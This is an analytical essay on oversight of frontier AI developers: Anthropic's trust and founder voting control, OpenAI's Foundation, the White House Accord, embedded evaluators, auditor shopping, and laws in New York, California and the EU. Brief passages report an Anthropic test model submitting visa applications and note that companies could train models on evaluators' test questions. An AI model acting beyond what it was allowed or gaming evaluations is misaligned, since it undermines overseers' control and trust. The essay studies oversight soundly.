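When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe, because the structure was an experiment, but did not publish the percentages required. Critics thought the failsafe might defeat the Trust's purpose. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

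The charter in force just before the listing didn't show how secure the Trust was. loops found nothing in it that let shareholders override the Trust, and converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the Trust can appoint. loops thought Anthropic might release both documents with its listing papers, but argued that it should not wait.

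Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving the founders and employees, acting together, the power to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the new structure protects the Trust well against outside investors. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company, worth about $160 billion at the offer price, but its shares carry no votes, so it couldn't abolish the Trust to protect its investment.

The Trust is less secure against the founders, whose judgement it is partly meant to check. They would need only the employees' agreement to weaken it. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission, so they might well refuse, especially if the trustees explained their objections publicly. But they also work for the founders, and many own stock or options. A delay that cut the share price by a third could cost some of them more than a year's salary.

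A trust that nobody could overrule would be a stronger commitment device, but also a dangerous one, because nobody could correct trustees who became incompetent or developed an eccentric view of what benefits humanity. Anthropic says it wants to keep some flexibility in case circumstances change. A reasonable compromise might be to require a long waiting period and a public explanation before any override takes effect. The founders and employees could still replace bad trustees, but not in the middle of an argument about a particular model.

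### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI gives its nonprofit parent more formal power than Anthropic gives its Trust. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commercial business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the Group's directors and can remove them at any time. It received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

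State attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because they are responsible for protecting assets that nonprofits hold for charitable purposes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted several conditions. On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In the earlier example, they could not count the $4 billion that further tests would cost shareholders. They could still release the model immediately, but they would have to argue that this was better for humanity. The directors also decide whether a question is about safety.

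The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safety measures and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not a member of the Group's board but may observe its meetings. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major governance changes. These protections are stronger than those of an ordinary PBC, and public officials can enforce them.

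But the Foundation is not very separate from the company it supervises. At the time of the restructuring, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the Group's board, so to replace the Group's board they would have had to dismiss themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors, one of them the committee's chairman, would not sit on the Group's board. That is an improvement, but two directors are too few to outvote the rest.

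The Foundation's shares create another conflict of interest. Its original 26% would be worth $364 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, although new investors will have diluted that percentage. The Foundation can spend the money on curing diseases, so its directors may believe that a higher share price helps humanity. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, because the Trust's share is worth nothing.

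The attorneys general could also relax their conditions. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who expects OpenAI to ask for changes if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Formal power may also be hard to use. OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned within days.

### Founder control without a mission trust

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of the shares but has about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's recent listing also concentrated power with Musk. Neither company has a body like the Trust or the Foundation to choose its directors.

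A founder with this much control can ignore a bad quarter, but can also ignore warnings about harm. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and they couldn't outvote Zuckerberg. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter.

In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should consider the damage its business does to the rest of the economy, which also affects investors who own shares in many companies. The court held that directors have to promote the value of their own company. Insulating a founder from shareholder pressure at best lengthens his time horizon, and doesn't address the harm his company does to others.

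| Company | Who chooses most directors | Do they profit from a higher share price? | Who outside the company can enforce its mission? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Shareholders with enough stock |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes, for its charitable work | Two attorneys general, and shareholders with enough stock |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes | Nobody |
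| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Yes | Nobody |

Founder control doesn't seem to deter investors. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. These figures measure shareholders' returns, not the effects on anyone else. Successful founders may also be better able to demand extra votes in the first place.

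Anthropic has copied part of this model. It warns in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or carry out an unwanted merger, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Anthropic justifies the structure by calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Outside shareholders cannot reconsider that judgement if it turns out to be wrong.

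Four of Anthropic's seven founders have to agree before they can use the Class F votes, so one person's change of character matters less than it would at Meta or SpaceX. The founders also can't choose a majority of the board. But they have worked together for years, left OpenAI together and share many beliefs about AI. If they are all wrong about the same thing, requiring four of them to agree won't help. The Trust is the only part of the structure that could bring in a different view, so its independence matters more than the number of founders.

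### The vagueness of "the benefit of humanity"

These structures protect a mission that people can interpret in very different ways. Directors can cite the long-term benefit of humanity to support faster training if they think careful developers have to stay at the frontier, or to support a pause if they fear losing control of AI. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what rivals did, and it withdrew that promise without changing its charter.

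The charter's wording has also changed. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version committed the company to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording is a slightly more useful guide because it rules out a plan that does well for ten years and then ends in disaster, but it doesn't specify how much risk of disaster is acceptable.

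A more precise purpose could have caused problems. If Anthropic had promised in 2021 never to train a model above a certain size, it might now be avoiding safe large models while still being allowed to train dangerous small ones. Precise rules about how a company makes decisions are probably easier to write. OpenAI, for example, requires its directors to disregard profit on safety questions and gives its safety committee the right to stop a release. Anthropic could require its safety and risk committee to approve each major model and publish its reasons. Outsiders could check whether the committee had done so, even if they disagreed about what benefits humanity.

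### Computing contracts and the share price

Anthropic's structure protects it fairly well from shareholders' votes, but not from the need to pay its bills. According to Bercea, it has committed to spending about $900.9 billion, mostly on computing capacity, although some of that depends on contract conditions.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
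| SpaceX's AI subsidiary | Up to $120.5 billion | Contracts running into 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its new shares raised about $79 billion before fees, and a private sale of Class N shares was to add $26 billion. These total about $237 billion, roughly a quarter of the commitments, so most of the money has to come from customers or future investors.

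Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier. If this growth continues, the company may be able to pay for its computing contracts without difficulty. But a long delay on safety grounds would threaten the growth that the contracts rely on. If the payments were spread evenly over eight years, they would come to about $113 billion a year, so Anthropic would owe around $56 billion during a six-month pause. The directors might still decide to pause, but the contracts would make that much more expensive than it was when Anthropic was small.

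Some of the suppliers are also shareholders. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy about $10 billion of non-voting stock in the private sale, and Microsoft was another buyer. They can't vote against a delay, but Anthropic needs their data centres and chips, and may need more of their money. SpaceX's AI subsidiary competes with Anthropic while renting computing capacity to it.

The share price also affects people inside the company. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. Staff and non-founder directors could sell up to 315 million shares that day, while the founders can't sell most of theirs for up to a year. At the offer price, each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion, of which about $4 billion would remain after the 80% donation. A 10% fall would cost each founder $400 million of the money they intend to keep. It would also make Anthropic's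 stock less attractive to researchers whom rivals want to hire, which could matter more to the founders than their own wealth.

Anthropic says it has already turned down some business. It restricts access to its Mythos model, and it doesn't offer image or video generation because it prefers to use its computing power for research and safety. Pausing the automation of AI research would be a much harder test. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If investors believe this, a pause would hurt the share price far more than the lack of video generation does.

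## Outside checks on AI companies

Directors who vote to delay a model may lower the value of their own shares, whereas an outside inspector who owns no shares has no such reason to approve a release. This is the main attraction of a middle position in which companies build AI and people with some independence from them check the work. Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, which leaves the safety rules to the host government, would also need such inspectors.

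Outside checks attach an early penalty to a distant harm, though they don't make executives more patient. In the earlier example, executives who discount at 10% and bear only 1% of the harm count it as 0.06. If they also face an even chance of a penalty of 10 next year for the shortcut that causes the harm, they count the penalty as 0.5 × 10 / 1.1, or about 4.5. The penalty counters both their impatience and the externality, because it comes soon and falls on them.

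How well outside checks work depends on whether a bad finding has consequences for the company, who picks the reviewers, who pays them, and what they are allowed to see.

### The White House Accord

The least binding arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

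The accord has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

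Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The promises could still have some legal effect, because American law forbids companies from deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission might bring a case against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent audit.

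Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company therefore picks and pays its own auditor and decides how much to show it. A bad finding goes to the company's board committee, which is likely to be much weaker at Meta than at OpenAI because Zuckerberg controls Meta's board.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A voluntary agreement gives companies no protection from such suits.

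On 3 December the signatories and the administration agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
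| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" the board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but they may not learn what the auditor found, because neither the accord's four layers nor the December dates cover publishing the audit.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed a closer form of inspection in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI promised something similar.

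Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that access had begun for METR, an outside evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

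This is a big improvement on outside review of a company's own report. It matters most for models that a company uses internally for months before release, because an outside tester might otherwise see such a model only after any damage had been done.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and it needs permission to publish. Anthropic plans a middle level of access that would give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak, and that Anthropic became more open as its talks went on.

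Anthropic picks the evaluators and says that they shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR, which relies on donations, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits. But Accenture, another evaluator, has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe, because in December 2025 it announced a large partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers.

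In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, many of them move in the same social circles as people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees.

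Critics are right that METR has no authority over Anthropic, but they go too far in calling the arrangement meaningless. If Anthropic expelled METR after an unwelcome finding, investors and regulators would notice, and the company would have to explain itself. That embarrassment would hurt a listed company that sells itself as careful.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises American banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing until it fixed its controls, and kept the limit in place for seven years. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so Anthropic faces much smaller consequences than a bank does.

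Bank supervision also shows that working inside a company can weaken an inspector's judgement. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report described excessive deference to banks and a culture in which staff hesitated to disagree with their superiors. METR's staff lack the legal powers and public employer that those supervisors had, though they may find it easier to speak out.

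Outside evaluators and AI companies both have secrets to protect. An evaluator who tests a model through the company's ordinary interface reveals the test questions, and the company could then train the model to do well on them. If the company handed over the model instead, it could be stolen. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini without receiving the model, using questions that Google never saw. Special hardware let both sides verify which program was running. Google still controlled part of the system that both sides had to trust, but the pilot weakens the excuse that confidentiality makes serious outside testing impossible.

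### Private regulators with a government licence

In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets*, an idea they developed in a 2023 paper. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that show they can get companies to meet them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would set detailed rules for its clients and inspect them. The regulators would compete for clients, and the government would cancel the licence of any whose clients missed the targets.

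The proposal is meant to make regulation faster. A private regulator can pay the salaries that AI researchers expect and change a test within a week, while a legislature only has to revise the target occasionally. A company that dislikes clumsy rules can switch to a regulator that achieves the same safety at lower cost, but there is a danger that it might choose one that achieves less safety instead.

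How the government pays regulators could make a large difference. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) modelled a regulatory market as a repeated game, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they caught worked badly. Companies learned to behave well when their regulator was competent, so competent regulators had nobody to catch, earned no bounties and stopped investing in better tests. It worked better to pay every regulator by default and withhold the money from any that missed unsafe behaviour it should have found.

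Judging a regulator requires somebody to discover what it missed. Self-driving cars crash often enough for a government to compare the crash rates of different regulators' clients. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so the government would need a substitute, such as giving regulators models with hidden faults and counting how many of the faults they find.

Two California bills have taken up part of this idea. SB 813 began in 2025 as something close to a regulatory market. Its early version would have had the state attorney general approve private bodies as competent to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The 2025 text of AB 1405 set up a register in which auditors had to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and it let people report an auditor's misconduct to that agency.

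According to Crowell & Moring, the laws that California enacted in the autumn of 2026 create a process to validate AI auditors. This is useful even if few developers have to hire an auditor, because buyers, insurers and other states can rely on the same list of validated auditors. The legal defence in the early version of SB 813 was riskier, because a company would pay well for a certificate that protected it in court even if nobody believed the certificate.

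### What Illinois, New York and the EU require

Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, a law that requires developers to undergo safety audits. This closes a gap in the voluntary schemes, in which the companies that most need an audit are the least likely to ask for one.

New York's RAISE Act relies on disclosure. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

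The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest powers of any law in this group. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Developers must test such models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

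These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models placed on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, a date the EU kept when it postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and examine the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

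The Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Many follow a code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. The code generally calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

| Design | Who picks the checker | Who pays | What the checker may see | What follows from a bad finding |
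| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | A report to a committee of the board |
| METR at Anthropic | The company | METR's donors | Most internal systems | METR publishes it |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state | The state | Safety frameworks and incident reports | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulatory market | The company, from a licensed list | The company | Whatever the licensed regulator's rules require | Penalties for the company, and a lost licence for a regulator that fails |
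| EU AI Act | The Commission | Mainly the Commission | Documents and, if necessary, the model | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, or an order to withdraw the model |

### Is a fine large enough?

A hypothetical company has yearly revenue of $80 billion, close to Anthropic's at the end of October. It has promised six more months of safety tests but would earn an extra $4 billion by skipping them. If skipping them breaks the law and the authorities have a 50% chance of proving it, the company's expected cost is half the penalty.

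| Penalty | Size | Expected cost | Expected gain from skipping the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | $3,999.5 million |
| $1 million a day for 180 days | $180 million | $90 million | $3,910 million |
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Three-month ban on sales, if half of revenue is profit | $10 billion | $5 billion | −$1 billion |

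The daily fine comes from a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, which would ban developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in federal testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the minimum fine of $1 million a day as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That amount would have hurt most companies when the senators wrote the bill, but in this example it takes away about 2% of the gain.

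A fine would have to reach $8 billion, or 10% of turnover, for the company to gain nothing from the violation. If the authorities had only a 10% chance of proving the violation, the fine would have to reach $40 billion. Delay also weakens fines. If the EU imposed its maximum fine four years later, executives who discount at 10% a year would value the expected cost at $820 million instead of $1.2 billion.

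The table leaves out lawsuits by victims, lost customers and the chance that a court makes the company withdraw its model, so real companies stand to lose more than it shows. Still, the size of New York's fines alone is too small to deter a rich developer. The fines do make it awkward to conceal an incident, and they give the attorney general a reason to investigate.

Better inspection can do as much as a bigger fine. If evaluators inside the company raised the chance of proving a violation from 50% to 90%, the expected cost of the EU's maximum fine would rise from $1.2 billion to almost $2.2 billion. Requiring an auditor to approve a model before release is even more effective, because the company can't earn the $4 billion until the model passes. But this also gives the company a strong reason to look for an auditor who will approve it.

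### Capture and shopping for lenient auditors

Credit-rating agencies are the best-known example of how outside checks can fail. They rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. American regulators also wrote the ratings into their rules, so banks and pension funds needed highly rated investments whether or not they trusted the ratings.

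Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into new securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that disliked a proposed rating could hire another agency. The official inquiry into the crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and that 83% of the mortgage securities it rated that highly that year were later downgraded. The agencies settled claims over their ratings about a decade later, with Standard & Poor's paying about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's paying $864 million in 2017.

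A company that shops around for an auditor can mislead people even when every auditor is honest. If three auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a company that hires one at random has a 20% chance of getting a wrong pass. If it can try all three and publish the best result, the chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³), provided that the auditors' mistakes are independent. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that shopping for ratings does more damage when assets are complex, because honest ratings then differ more, and frontier models are at least as hard to judge as mortgage securities.

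Moody's had thousands of clients, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an AI auditor that offended one of them could lose a large part of its income.

The most convincing remedy comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors regularly reported figures just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

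A government could assign AI auditors in the same way and pay them through a levy on developers. It would need enough qualified auditors to choose from, so lists like California's are a sensible first step. It would also need an agreed measurement that auditors could repeat, because without a standard an auditor can approve almost anything without lying. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the third-party audits in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law rely on methods that do not yet exist.

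Some remedies don't require better science. A law could make companies register each audit before it begins and publish every result, so they could no longer show only the best one. It could also bar auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit or taking jobs there soon afterwards.

AI companies will probably resist losing the right to choose who checks them. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to new securities. The final law replaced that plan with a study, and issuers still choose their agencies.

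### The Super Intelligence Force and Congress

The Trump administration has so far preferred coordination to new rules. On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and led with him by the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and a defence undersecretary. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton had already rejected a pause on more advanced models and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms.

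Product liability applies only after harm has happened and a court has traced it to a product, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on biosecurity, "model control and accountability", and risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

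The Force's most practical project is a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar incidents. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification but announced no penalty for it. New York's 72-hour rule will carry a penalty from January.

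Since the midterm elections on 3 November, the clearest federal steps have again come from the administration. The December meeting set dates for the accord. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force, which will coordinate investigations and advise on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its purpose as coordinating enforcement, protecting American AI from misuse and supporting innovation. The task force could help punish crimes, but it doesn't give anyone the job of inspecting a model before release.

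The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that a licensed private organisation would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, and an auditor would certify that the company follows it. Judging the framework is important because a company could fully comply with a weak one.

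The bill counts an event as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk. Audits would be annual, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent danger on that scale. A suspension would threaten a company with $80 billion in revenue far more than any fine in New York would.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

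## Evidence on whether governments or companies are more short-sighted

A single case rarely shows whether a government or company is short-sighted. When a bill like the FRONTIER Act stays in committee for months, its sponsors may blame short-sighted colleagues, but those colleagues may simply dislike the bill. A company that releases a model early may be impatient, or it may believe the model is safe. Social scientists have therefore looked for patterns across thousands of elections, budgets and investments. Almost none of this research concerns AI, and some of it applies to AI much better than the rest.

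### Voters and disasters

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) is the study people most often cite as evidence that voters are short-sighted. It compares federal spending on disasters such as floods and storms with votes for president in more than 3,000 American counties, across the five elections from 1988 to 2004. It separates relief, which helps people after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood barriers and emergency planning. It also compares each county with itself at other elections, so lasting differences between counties can't explain the results.

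Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on disaster preparedness won no votes, even though each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Government spending was largely consistent with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

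The $15 figure is the least certain of these numbers. With statistical error, the saving within one cycle could range from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. Officials presumably also chose the most useful projects first, so the next dollar would save less. The result about votes is more certain, because even at the top of the error range, voters reward preparedness less than a fifth as much as relief.

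But it isn't obvious that voters ignored future protection because they were short-sighted. Healy and Malhotra found that spending in the year before an election won no more votes than earlier spending. Voters also rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and not, for example, money for clearing debris, so they ignored some immediate help as well.

Voters may not know about preparedness. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 American adults in 2021 which kind of spending should come first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. The survey also described governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, after the pandemic had faded from the news, found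 a similar preference for prevention.

Survey respondents can endorse prevention without paying for it, and neither sample was random. Actual votes offer some support for the survey results. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had called, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. However, only 11 were on disaster prevention, and some of those came soon after a disaster.

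The two studies are compatible because Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, whereas real voters see disaster relief on the news and rarely hear about a levee that held. The same problem probably applies to AI, where a successful safety rule would be at least as hard to notice. If so, governments might gain more from publicising what their safety institutes find than from shielding officials from voters.

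Public attention to a disaster also fades. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but not by enough to explain the drop. After a serious AI accident, a government might have about a year to pass a law while voters still cared.

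### Impatience or distrust?

People might also reject a long-term policy because they don't believe politicians will carry it out. Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, described a reform of Social Security, the American public pension, to 1,067 adults. The reform would raise taxes and trim benefits a little now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. They randomly told each person that, without the reform, the trouble would begin in 5, 10 or 40 years. Support, on a scale from 0 to 100, was about 10 points higher among people told 5 years than among those told 40.

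The date made no detectable difference to people who trusted the government not to waste much money. Among those who distrusted it, willingness to pay was 18 points higher for the five-year version. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Jacobs and Matthews studied a second wave of respondents and again found that uncertainty explained much of the effect, with little sign of pure impatience.

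The researchers' evidence about timing is stronger than their evidence about trust, because they could randomly assign dates but not how much people trusted. When they assured some respondents that experts thought the plan would work, confidence in it hardly rose. In the 2008 analysis, only one of three questions about trust gave the expected result, and it did so most clearly for one of three measures of support. Later experiments have not all found that trust makes a difference. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* says that the usual survey questions don't separate impatience from dislike of risk, so it is hard to rule out impatience.

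If distrust is the main obstacle, commitment devices should help. Jacobs and Matthews found that binding rules on spending increase support, so a levy on AI developers to fund safety research might be more popular if the law reserved the money for that research. They also report, in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), that Americans are more willing to pay for infrastructure when their local government is in charge instead of Congress.

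The pension experiment applies only partly to AI, because most AI safety laws don't impose a visible tax on voters. The wait for the laws' benefits may also be much shorter than 40 years, or even than five, if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right.

### Do politicians plan around elections?

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus proposed the *political business cycle*. In his model, voters remember recent unemployment better than older unemployment, and inflation responds slowly to policy. A government can therefore create jobs before an election, and the resulting inflation comes afterwards. Nordhaus tested this on data from nine countries for 1947 to 1972. He found a marked cycle in the United States, West Germany and New Zealand, modest signs of one in France and Sweden, and none in Australia, Britain, Canada or Japan.

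Later tests gave less support to the theory that governments boost the economy before elections. Alberto Alesina and Nouriel Roubini (1992) studied 18 rich countries from 1960 to 1987 and found no regular boom in growth or employment before elections, though inflation tended to rise after them. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen (2005) found that budget deficits in 68 democracies grew around elections, but new democracies accounted for the pattern. In established democracies, voters and journalists may have learned to recognise attempts to win votes this way.

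This is modestly encouraging about democracy, but it is limited evidence about how governments will handle AI. A journalist can look up the deficit within months, whereas a government's neglect of AI safety may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

Argentina provides clearer evidence that politicians' time horizons affect their behaviour. It used lotteries to set the terms of some legislators: two or four years in the lower house in 1983, and two, four or six years in the senate in 2001. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi (2011) found that legislators with longer terms worked harder, by measures such as attendance and the number of bills they introduced. Because the terms were assigned by lottery, their length very likely caused the difference. The researchers' explanation is that legislators put in more effort when they will be in office long enough to benefit from it. This supports longer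 terms, but a legislator with a six-year term may still not care what happens in 2050.

### Pensions and long-term investment

Democracies sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades later. Jacobs (2016) treats such choices as a struggle over who gains as well as when. In his 2011 book, *Governing for the Long Term*, he examined ten decisions about public pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He concluded that governments invested when they felt secure enough to withstand anger over the costs, believed the investment would pay off, and had institutions that let them impose those costs despite the objections of organised groups.

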